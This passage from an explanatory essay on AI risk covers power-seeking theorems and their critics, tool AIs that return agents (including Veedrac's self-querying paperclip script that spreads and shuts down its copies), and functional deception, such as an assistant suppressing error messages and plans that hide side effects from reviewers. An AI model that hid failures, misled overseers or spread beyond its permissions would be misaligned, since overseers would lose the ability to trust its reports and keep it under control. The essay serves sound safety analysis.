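In the third row, harmful plans are ten times as likely to work as harmless ones, just as in the easy task. The search is much stronger, but the harmful share stays at 1%. A search isn't dangerous just because it is strong, so the argument holds only if the advantage of harmful plans grows as tasks get harder.

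One commenter, JBlack, thought that people have already put a lot of effort into improving the things they care about, so a plan that is much more effective than existing ones probably gets its advantage by making something worse that nobody told the search to protect. JBlack expected harmless plans that work to become scarce faster than harmful ones, because a more complicated world has more ways for a plan to be unexpectedly harmful than unexpectedly good.

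There are also reasons to expect the advantage to stay small. A plan to seize a laboratory has to defeat the owners and the police, while a harmless plan does not. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who took part in the discussion, said that gaining power is hard because other people push back. Soares, who largely agreed with Wentworth, admitted that "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error" might cure cancer. If that is what a cure takes, a ruthless program and an honest one would both spend most of their time waiting for similar test results. None of the participants estimated the advantage for a real task.

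### Chess in place of cancer

Ngo objected to the argument in the post's top-voted comment. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, which included beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very probably failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Since the wording is the same for every task, something else must determine whether the argument holds for curing cancer.

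Ngo suggested that people need a lot of agency to cure cancer partly because evolution left them badly suited to abstract thinking, which is also why machines easily beat them at chess. He thought a less agentic system might therefore beat them at curing cancer too. Several people answered that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous even if it were only asked to win at chess, since it might drug its grandmaster opponent. Ngo agreed, but his question was how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be. He hoped it would be much better at science than at taking over the world.

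Chess engines show that a very strong search can be harmless. The commenter DaemonicSigil guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, while the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated. Founding a billion-dollar company is difficult and involves the real world at every step. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it.

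DaemonicSigil replied that nobody knows the threshold. An algorithm that is very good at trading shares might build a billion-dollar company safely. But if the company has to make a real product in an industry full of competitors, the AI has to outwit them, and it is a small step from that to outwitting humans in general. Another commenter described a different method, in which the AI starts a modest software company and then destabilizes the government until hyperinflation makes the company worth a billion dollars.

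Isolation can affect either part of the formula. A chess engine considers only legal moves, so none of its candidates is harmful, and an advantage in the scoring can't change that. Isolation can also keep harmful plans from having an advantage in the scoring. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined using unlimited computing power to try every arrangement of a hundred atoms, simulating each one in a vacuum or in ordinary air. Some arrangements would be poisons, and some might be drugs that make people less worried about AI. The search wouldn't favor them, because its simulation contains no people for them to affect, though one could still turn up by chance.

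Tailcalled applied the same idea to cancer. If a search can return only a chemical mixture to inject into patients, the mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and do research until they find a cure. But such a mixture needs an enormous number of parts that work together, so it is probably much rarer among the candidates than an ordinary drug. A more typical bad result would be a mixture that kills both the cancer and the patient. Predicting the robots' effects on society would also take far more computation than predicting a drug's effects on one body, which would make such a plan easier to catch. But if the search returns a program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone, and gaining more would be a much smaller step. Tailcalled expected people to build systems that return programs anyway, because systems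 that can do many things in the world are worth so much money.

Even in chess, things outside the game affect which plan is best when the search advises a human player. One commenter imagined an oracle looking for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It might account for the risk that its own player will have a heart attack, get arrogant or spoil the position. So it tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about an affair, and tries to lose as gracefully as possible. This plan is better than any sequence of moves because it still works if the player blunders.

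Another commenter, Garrett Baker, thought a planner is safe if people can state exactly what they want in every situation it can model, or if they can check that its advice won't have disastrous consequences. A planner that relies on the first condition must also be unable to work out that a larger world exists. A chess engine meets this requirement, but a language model doesn't, because it learned about people, police and grandmasters from the same text it learned chess from.

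### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and several colleagues had already made a similar argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), but they counted goals instead of plans. They modeled an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They then rearranged the rewards among the states in every possible way and found the best behavior for each arrangement. An agent that gets shut down stays in one state forever. Few arrangements make that the best state to stay in, so the best behavior usually avoids shutdown. More generally, moves that keep more options open are best under most arrangements. They call this seeking power, because they define an agent's power as how well it can do, on average, across many possible goals.

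Real AI systems don't find the best possible behavior. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result without assuming that they do. It uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Being killed by the ghost is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is worth the most in the other four.

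The theorem is about any way of making decisions that has an adjustable setting, such as a table of points. It compares two sets of outcomes, A (the ghost) and B (the two fruits). The decision-maker is *retargetable* from A to B, *n* times over, if it meets three conditions:

1. For every setting that leads it to favor A, there are *n* ways of rearranging the setting that lead it to favor B.
2. The rearranged settings are all ones it could actually have.
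3. No two of the rearranged settings are the same, even if they started from different settings.

It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favor B as favor A. The proof matches each rearrangement that favors A with *n* of its own that favor B. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2. If staying alive leads to a hundred times as many outcomes as dying, then typically at least a hundred times as many settings favor staying alive.

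Many decision-makers meet these conditions, including some that don't want anything. One draws several options at random and keeps the best, which a search process could do without any goals. Others accept any option that is good enough, or choose at random from the best few percent. Even a decision-maker that always picks the worst outcome avoids the ghost in four of the six cases.

The Pac-Man example also shows what the theorem leaves out. If the search draws a single outcome at random, it gets a fruit two-thirds of the time, whatever the points are. If the ghost is worth the most, the search picks it five times in nine with two draws and about 98% of the time with ten. A stronger search follows its scoring function more closely, but averaged over all six orders, it still picks a fruit two-thirds of the time, however many draws it makes.

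Turner and Tadepalli argue that ability matters for a different reason. Better training methods are useful because they are retargetable, meaning that people can direct them at many different outcomes. In the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to explore many rooms. A well-known learning algorithm from 2015 never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. A better algorithm can learn to leave. If it stays in the first room because it gets points for keys, its designers can swap the point values of keys and swords, and it will go looking for a sword elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. They also list cases where their results are not concerning or do not apply, such as an AI whose aims match human interests, or one that isn't retargetable.

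Most AI planners are obviously retargetable, since people can ask them for anything. But the theorem is about how many goals favor keeping options open in a given situation, whereas Wentworth took one goal, curing cancer, and counted the plans that would achieve it. The theorem doesn't answer his question because it doesn't estimate how much likelier a harmful plan for curing cancer is to work than a harmless one. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, Turner gave two results, which are also about the number of goals. He said that in one very simple world, the tendency to seek power grows exponentially with the world's complexity if the goals can depend on everything the agent observes, but only in proportion to it for other kinds of goals.

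### Objections to the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes claims that people often treat as the same, then concentrates on three of the challenges. Power may be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

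This is a good reply to arguments about agents, but a weaker one to the claim about plans. Suppose a search scores plans only by their chance of success. If robbing a bank makes a plan more likely to succeed, the search will rank that plan above an otherwise identical one without the robbery. The search has no other values to weigh against the money unless its builders put them into the scoring or the candidates.

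One of Thorstad's three challenges is that the theorems are not about disempowering people. An agent has more power in Turner's sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whether it wants to save the whales or drink green tea. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that the best behavior would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad thinks they gave little argument for this.

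Another challenge involves an imagined place called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states where the AI does harmless things like counting sheep. The AI can move freely within the network but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. So either designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or a sensible AI would see that its states are all much the same and treat it like being shut down. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict an AI's behavior from the number of states available to it.

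Plan counting would have the same problem if every plan counted equally. Anyone could make harmless plans the majority by listing a million versions of one harmless plan that differ only in the color of the laboratory walls. The formula with Bayes' rule avoids this because it weights plans by probability. A million versions with a combined one-in-a-thousand chance of being considered count the same as a single plan with that chance.

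Thorstad's last challenge is about rearranging values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who likes robbing old ladies, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions, most rearrangements favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of AI systems that can learn values and are trained reasonably well, even if their learning and training are imperfect.

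The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow investigated instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that even this agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires and choices that give it more options later. Some of these biases conflict. In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he explained that an early choice that opens up more options is part of more possible plans, which favors it, but also makes the future less predictable, which counts against it. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer other agents to interact with.

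The bias against chance is the bias most relevant to goal-less search. A search that ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed has this bias by design, whatever outcome people ask for. The question about Madrid is an example, because it protects the plan against accidents on the player's side. People who might interfere with a plan are a source of chance, and so are a regulator's decisions.

Critics objected to the probability distribution Gallow used over the agent's desires, and he replied that they should say which distribution to use instead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, but argues that in many situations no available option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. Knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict what they will do in those cases.

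### Where the candidates come from

Nobody builds an AI that examines every possible plan and picks the best one. A language model produces plans using habits it learned from human writing and from later training. In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily make it try to get as much reward as possible. Turner and Tadepalli repeat this warning in a footnote to their paper.

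If a model writes a single plan and stops, the only selection is whatever happened in training. Picking the best of ten answers adds about 3 bits of selection. In the invented hard case, only one candidate in 500,000 works, so ten attempts would include a working plan about one time in 50,000. A model used this way is far more likely to return a useless plan than one that cures cancer by harming people.

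The base distribution also determines how many candidates are harmful. Human writing contains many examples of researchers raising money, asking permission and recruiting volunteers, and a model is generally easier to train toward behavior that appears often in its data. In the last row of the table, harmful plans are a thousand times more likely to work, but they are so rare among the candidates that the search returns one only about 0.1% of the time.

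Thorstad tested this informally with a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, what it would do if it were superintelligent and had only this aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that such models rarely write obviously monstrous plans. But this was one conversation, and Thorstad described the harmful plan to the model himself. A strong search would be more likely to turn up a harmful plan that nobody had thought to ask about.

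The blogger nostalgebraist made a related point about people, who do less damage than a naive version of the argument predicts. Humans have complicated values and are much better at searching for plans than anything else known, so by that argument they should constantly harm each other with ruthless plans. Nostalgebraist's explanation was that people's goals keep changing in response to others. Someone might set out to get a new job and want something different by the end. An oracle that receives a fixed question has no such process, although the person asking can change the question.

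Human writing provides less protection on tasks that no human has managed. It contains plans for treating cancer, but no complete plan for curing it, so a search that finds one has to go beyond the examples. Human writing also describes many successful frauds, coups and heists.

Training can also change the base distribution. In the hard case, half of the successful plans are harmful, so if developers reward the model for successful plans without checking how they succeeded, the share of harmful candidates rises from one in a thousand towards one in two. If this shift carried over completely to a second task of the same kind, half of the candidates there would be harmful. Harmful plans would still be a thousand times likelier to work, so about 99.9% of the successful plans would be harmful. In a real model, only part of the shift might carry over, and we can't work out how much by counting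 plans.

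## How a plan takes effect when the system only answers

A harmful plan on a screen does nothing until someone or something acts on it. Yudkowsky thought one line of code could close this gap, though somebody still has to write it. A person may follow the plan without understanding what it does. The answer may be a program that takes effect as soon as someone runs it. A company may also have connected the planner to tools long before anyone asks for the plan, because customers pay for that.

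### A person carries out the plan

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a future language model, for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and GPT-N would have told him if he had. Once the design is widely used, other people are bound to work out how to do this, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

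This differs somewhat from the plans Wentworth had in mind when he ranked cures for cancer, where the harmful steps made success more likely. The potential to become a bomb doesn't make a generator any better at powering a house, so a search would neither favor nor avoid designs with that flaw. If one in ten workable designs has it, the search returns a flawed one about a tenth of the time. One commenter considered the case where every easy design has the flaw. In that case, no search for an easy design could return a safe one.

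Wentworth doesn't think the user can be relied on to catch the problem, because people don't fully understand what they want and can't work out all the consequences of a big change. He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. The dangers of a saw are obvious, but powerful AI is valuable mainly for problems that are too complicated for people, who don't know which questions to ask about them. People also can't take back information once an AI has shared it. Limiting AI systems to actions that humans can undo, as some people had suggested, would therefore stop them from sharing any information, and an AI that shares none isn't much use.

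A commenter found this too obvious to argue, since nobody thinks a knife is safe in every hand either. The usual argument for tool AI is only that a tool wouldn't work against its users. Wentworth replied with the example of an airplane, which he thought was the B-52, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until the designers put a rubber wheel on one of the levers. He thought AI had the same kind of problem in a far worse form. If safety depends on the users, every user has to ask the right questions every time, whereas designers would have to ask them only once.

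Suppose that any designer or user overlooks a serious danger one time in a thousand. A single designer then has a 99.9% chance of catching it. If 10,000 users each have to catch it themselves, we should expect about ten to miss it, and the chance that all of them catch it is about 1 in 22,000. The commenter replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them. If we expect 0.1 disasters in the first year and that number halves every year, the expected total never exceeds 0.2, however long people use the technology. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much harm one disaster does, and a warhead built in a garage could do about as much as any consumer product can.

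Another commenter saw the scenario as a case of misuse, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI could spread dangerous technology and that the remedies would include not releasing a model's parameters to the public. That fairly describes the last step, where somebody builds the bomb on purpose, but the person who published the design meant no harm, and neither did the AI. A third commenter pointed out that a bomb takes more than a design. A truck driver once built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, but homemade nuclear bombs aren't widespread, because the materials are hard to get and the work is hard to hide. Wentworth's scenario removes that obstacle by making the generator cheap and simple to build.

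Selection in which designs get published can make the problem worse before the search starts. Suppose that 99% of the people who invent a fusion reactor notice that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% miss the danger and publish. A model that imitates published designs will write what one of those who published would have written, with no warning. The commenter who described this doubted that a text predictor would return a working design. A model that had learned enough about fusion to design a reactor would probably also have learned that nobody has built one that produces net power. It would then be more likely to write that no such reactor exists, or to imitate a crank or a work of fiction.

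### The answer is itself an agent

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about a text predictor that seems about as harmless as a very capable system could be. It has better intuition than any human, but it has no wants and no memory, and each of its answers takes the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It doesn't know what day it is or whom it is working for.

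The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. This time the model answers with a short shell script, which is a list of commands for a computer to run:

1. Send the model a note explaining that this is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, along with the command for querying the model again, and request a list of ideas.
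2. For each idea, query the model for code that would carry it out.
3. Run whatever code comes back.

The script is a very simple agent, since it has an objective and acts to reach it. The model didn't need a hidden motive to write it, because the objective came from the user's question and training had made the model good at producing the text a smart, helpful assistant would produce. Such an assistant might know that language models can write simple programs, and that trying many ideas at once is likely to get more paperclips than trying one. The model doesn't need a memory either, because the script repeats the note in every query.

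In the story, the user reads the script, works out what it does and decides not to run it, because the code might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. Veedrac then asks what would have happened if the user had run it. The script might have bought a lot of paperclips, or it might have crashed, because the model had guessed the name of the command for querying itself. The script as printed also misspells a variable, so it would have requested code for a blank idea each time.

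In the worst case, one query suggests that the programs should coordinate better. To do this, the next piece of code has to rebuild the parent script in a form it can modify. Further queries improve the new version, and the programs spread to other computers through a command in the user's history. One branch starts keeping a database of results and shuts down the others. The model is no smarter than before, but a large system of programs is now using it to pursue paperclips.

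The steps in this chain are much less certain than the script itself, and readers questioned several of them. One reader asked how a model with no concept of itself could notice that it was part of an agent. Veedrac answered that the model would only have to continue its prompt sensibly, and by then the prompt would describe the setup and request improvements. Another reader asked how one program could shut down the others. Veedrac replied that they all run with the same permissions, so an ordinary command would do it.

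If the user forbids the model to call itself, the next best answer is to get a different model and give it the same instructions. If the user wants only advice about running a paperclip factory, a good enough adviser might help invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could later misdirect. Veedrac thinks that being extremely good at general tasks brings dangerous things within reach, and that agents are just the most convenient of them. Veedrac added in the comments that nobody thinks a dog is dangerous because it is an agent.

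A reader summarized the post as holding that agency and the power to find good answers are independent, and Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. A critic replied that the claim was clearly false on any reasonable definition of either term. People have to think while they carry out a plan, the critic argued, so it is misleading to imagine a planner that works out every step and an agent that merely executes them. The critic thought Yudkowsky's remark about one line of code was true in the limit but confusing about realistic systems. Veedrac answered that being able to think of a good next step is different from taking it, and that the model in the story doesn't plan everything in advance but produces each step when something requests it.

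Veedrac's reply fits the script well, because the model supplies the next step and a few lines of code keep the process going. But it doesn't refute the critic's point about training. A system learns to recover from surprises by encountering them, and a model that has only predicted text has encountered few surprises caused by its own actions. The script in the story would probably get stuck for this reason.

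The same critic complained that the post read more like a story than an argument, because it began with a high-level intuition and then presented elaborate explanations of it as an argument. The critic later admitted to not having read the post particularly carefully, but the complaint is partly fair. The story shows that a model without goals could return an agent, but not how often that would happen.

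Another reader objected that most highly optimized answers are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous abilities, but the result is only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that the number was safe, because a number leaves so little room for anything else. But the shortest program that would get the measurement made could do almost anything along the way. The same point applies to isolation in chess, where an answer that must be a legal move can't contain a bribe.

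*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same forum, offers a reason to expect answers like the script. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan they can carry out with their own money, energy and influence. Their most effective resource is the AI itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The plan could do this without being explicit, for example by copying the AI's software into an agent, or by arranging for people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice. The post also suggests that the tool might be motivated to conceal this, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim about the tool's goals.

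Commenters asked for a concrete example. One said that a tool asked to make a million paperclips *and stop* wouldn't propose an agent, because an agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another commenter objected that people who ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells don't get directions to Timbuktu. The author thought it would be easy to construct a toy example where the tool's best plan is to become an agent, and said the main question was how far it would apply to the real world.

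### People connect the planner to tools

The user in Veedrac's story has to be persuaded by the answer, or at least curious enough to run it. Most people who now let AI systems act don't need to be persuaded or curious first. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* pointed to a program that lets people control a computer's command line in plain English through GPT-3, and predicted that somebody would build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button. Veedrac thought this was irrelevant because GPT-3 was too weak to be an existential risk.

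The blogger Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016 and revised since, explains why people would let an AI act without their approval. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, the person becomes a larger share of the delay, and the gain from removing them grows.

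People may also stop contributing anything of their own to the system's answers. In *advanced chess*, where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the human mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. He expects overseers in other fields to lose their skills in the same way, and he cites signs that work pressure was leading operators of American military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny.

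Gwern's second argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so with enough experience to know when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more photos of cats, and it will learn faster if it can request them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

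These examples are better evidence about training than about how people must use the finished system. Choosing photos and playing Go against oneself affect nothing outside a computer. A company could train a planner this way and still have it only print advice. The economic argument does apply to actions in the outside world, but Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change it predicts.

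Gwern also doubts that the standard example of a tool, Karnofsky's Google Maps, is really one. It shows routes and leaves the driving to people, but millions of people follow those routes, which changes the traffic that the software then measures. Google presumably also runs constant experiments to increase how much people use the service. A single driver asking for directions would notice none of this, and Gwern calls the service a "secret agent" whose real objective is hard to see.

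AI companies are now openly trying to make their systems agentic, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about AI risk, says they are doing this because it makes business sense and users want it. Coding assistants edit files, run tests, read the error messages and try again, often without anyone approving each step. The harness that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* described in 2026 does the same job as the paperclip script, but it was written by professionals and it works.

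*llms as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that LLMs aren't an existential threat themselves but would speed things up when agents arrive, because agents could use planning ability that already exists. One response is to restrict agents and promote planners that only advise. The post considers the opposite, which is to speed up agents and slow down planners, so that influential agents appear before there is too much planning ability for them to use. That would delay the safer systems and bring the more dangerous ones sooner.

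### Where people can interrupt it

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, disaster requires only that one person publish the generator's design in good faith and that someone later use it to build a bomb. Before publication, one well-chosen question to the system would prevent this. Afterwards, no one can withdraw the design, and the only remaining defenses are the existing ones against homemade weapons, mainly control of materials. The system's designer can bring the danger to light earlier, for instance by having the system raise dangers without being asked. One commenter on the scenario wanted the system to hold back until it believed that the user understood the implications.

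The paperclip script takes effect only if somebody runs it on a computer with access to something important. Declining is easy when the script is eight lines long and the user can read code, but harder when the program has 10,000 lines. If millions of people receive such programs, it is harder still to ensure that nobody runs one. A careful user could run the script on an isolated machine without passwords, payment details or an internet connection, which would prevent most harm but also stop the script from buying paperclips.

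When the planner is already connected to tools, a harmful plan can take effect without anyone misjudging it. Someone chose which actions the system could take, perhaps months earlier and without knowing what people would ask it for. The best time to intervene is when those permissions are set, because they can bar the system from bank accounts or require approval for anything irreversible. Requiring approval at each step is a weaker safeguard, because the reviewer is slow, usually finds nothing wrong and has competitors who no longer require approval.

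## Deception without an intention to deceive

A reviewer can object only to what a plan reveals. A schemer leaves out the damaging parts on purpose. A system with no intention to deceive may also leave them out, if it learned from the marks of earlier reviewers who rated plans higher without them. Whether the second case counts as deception depends on the definition.

### Definitions

Suppose an assistant installs software on people's computers. During training, people rated logs of its work and preferred those without error messages, so the assistant learned to suppress error messages. When an installation fails, the user sees a clean log and concludes that everything worked. Suppose also that nothing inside the assistant ever predicts what the user will believe.

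In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The assistant intends nothing in the ordinary sense, so on this view it has only misled the user. Without the requirement of intent, a white object that looks red in red light would count as deceiving people, and so would an innocent remark. If Steffi mentions a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, Paul may expect a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that Steffi has deceived Paul, but many reserve the word for intentional cases.

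Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined intent so that it can be tested from behavior alone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain the test with a small game. A fighter is strong nine times out of ten. Its rival can't see its strength, only whether it defends or retreats. The fighter gets 2 points if the rival doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The rival attacks only fighters that retreat. A weak fighter therefore gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, and the rival treats it as strong.

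To test for intent, we guarantee the outcome and check whether the behavior still scores best. If the rival were certain not to attack, a weak fighter would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending. It defends only because defending prevents the attack, so by this definition it intends to prevent the attack. Belief is also defined by behavior. The rival believes that the fighter is strong if the rival acts as it would after seeing that the fighter was strong, and would have acted differently after seeing that the fighter was weak. The fighter deceives the rival if it intentionally causes the rival's decision, the rival has a false belief, and the fighter doesn't share that belief.

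A search without goals can pass this test. In the example of the cure, the plan hides the deaths in an early trial from the regulator. If approval were certain, a plan without the concealment would score at least as well, so the search favors concealment only because of its effect on the regulator. The software assistant fails the test because its habits no longer change after training, so it would go on suppressing error messages even if users stopped caring about them. The training process did adjust to what raters liked, so any intent of this kind belongs to the training, not to the assistant.

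Biologists had to deal with deceivers that have no intentions long before AI researchers did. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out that a definition requiring intentions excludes the firefly, but merely dropping that requirement leaves no way to distinguish deception from error. They instead require that misleading be the *function* of the behavior, which for an evolved trait means roughly the effect that natural selection favored it for.

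In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues adapted another definition from the study of animal signals. An AI system deceives a person if the person responds to its signal, or to the lack of one, in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if some claim were true, but the claim is false. The clean log fits this definition if we count a good rating as the benefit, in line with Kenton and colleagues' suggestion to measure benefit by reward in training. If the assistant misreads a log and wrongly reports success, but gains no reward by doing so, it has made an error rather than deceived anyone. They left out intent because it is difficult to ascribe to existing AI systems, and possibly to future ones. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves it out for much the same reason, and distinguishes deception from *hallucination*,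 in which a model produces incorrect facts.

The benefit condition is hard to apply to a system without goals. Training gives it rewards, but a finished planner that prints an answer and stops gains nothing from the reader's response. Artiga and Paternotte reject the condition anyway, because they think deceivers usually benefit but don't have to. *Functional deception*, then, means causing a false belief in someone because a selection process favored outputs that cause such beliefs, whether or not anything intends it.

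*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an even broader definition, which describes an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, one player has such an incentive when it influences another player's decision only because that player lacks some information, and would have decided differently with it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reports to a guard whether a diamond is still in a vault. The system is rewarded for precision, so it reports in coordinates that no human can read, and the guard has to guess. The definition counts this as an incentive to deceive, which arises as a side effect of pursuing accuracy.

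The guard knows as little as a victim of functional deception, but no process selected the reports because they misled people. The two cases therefore need different remedies. Rewarding the system for readable reports would help the guard, but the software assistant produces misleading logs because readers liked them.

### Selection for approval

A search that ranks plans by their chance of success may favor ones that deceive whoever stands in the way, such as a regulator. If it instead ranks them by how a reviewer reacts, it may favor ones that deceive the reviewer.

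Suppose a company wants a plan for dealing with a drug's side effect, and its planner produces a thousand candidates. Ten remove the side effect. A hundred leave it in place but hide it from the reviewers, for example by ending the trial before it usually appears. The other 890 leave it in plain view. The reviewers approve 90% of the first group, 80% of the second and 5% of the third, which comes to 9, 80 and about 45 plans. Plans that hide the side effect are a tenth of the candidates but 60% of the approved plans. Whatever produced them need not have wanted to hide anything, and ending a trial early, for instance, is also a normal way to save money.

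Now suppose the reviewers become more careful and reject every plan with a visible side effect. They approve fewer bad plans, about 80 instead of 125, but 90% of the approved plans now hide the problem. A reviewer who judges the process by how the approved plans look will overestimate the improvement. If the planner then learns from these approvals, more of the next thousand candidates will hide side effects.

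An early example in a real system comes from 2017, when Paul Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the viewers. The robot had no information about the viewers or what they believed. Movements that looked like a grasp got good ratings, and this one was easier than grasping.

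Writing about language in 2021, Kenton and colleagues gave a related warning that any system with an incentive to convince people may end up deceiving them, because a simple lie is sometimes easier to believe than a complicated truth. They also hoped that what people find convincing would correlate well with what is true. Deception can occur even if it does, and how much the correlation protects against it depends on how strongly the search selects for being convincing. In the drug example, approval correlates well with quality, since reviewers approve 90% of the best plans and only 13% of the rest. But good plans are so rare that most of the approved ones still hide the problem.

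### Learning from partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this mathematically for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard method of training chat models on people's preferences. In its simplest form, people compare two examples of a system's behavior, and a learning algorithm infers from many comparisons how much each kind of behavior is worth. The system then learns to behave in the way with the highest inferred value. Earlier analyses assumed that the people see everything that happens. But a chat model may read web pages that its user never sees, and a coding assistant may do much of its work in the background.

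In Lang and colleagues' model, the system sees everything, and the human rater sees only some of it. The rater forms beliefs about the rest and judges the behavior by its expected value given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues assume that the bigger the difference between two examples, the more reliably raters pick the better-looking one. They know that real people are less consistent than this, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

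The paper's first example is a software assistant that, after installing graphics drivers, can try to install a second package, CUDA. It can try normally, try with a setting that discards error messages, or not try at all. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and discarded the errors.

In this illustration with invented numbers, the installation works 60% of the time. Success scores 10 points, a failure the user can see scores −10, and a failure nobody notices scores −20 because nobody repairs it. Skipping the package scores 0. A normal attempt therefore averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and an attempt that discards errors averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

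The rater judges a silent log by how likely it is to conceal a failure. If the rater thinks the probability is 10%, a silent log seems worth 0.1 × −20 = −2 points. An attempt with discarded errors has a 60% chance of producing a visible success and a 40% chance of producing a silent log, so it seems worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 points.

| Action | Real value | Apparent value, rater 10% suspicious | Apparent value, rater 60% suspicious |
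|---|---|---|---|
| Try normally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Try, discarding errors | −2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Skip the package | 0 | −2 | −12 |

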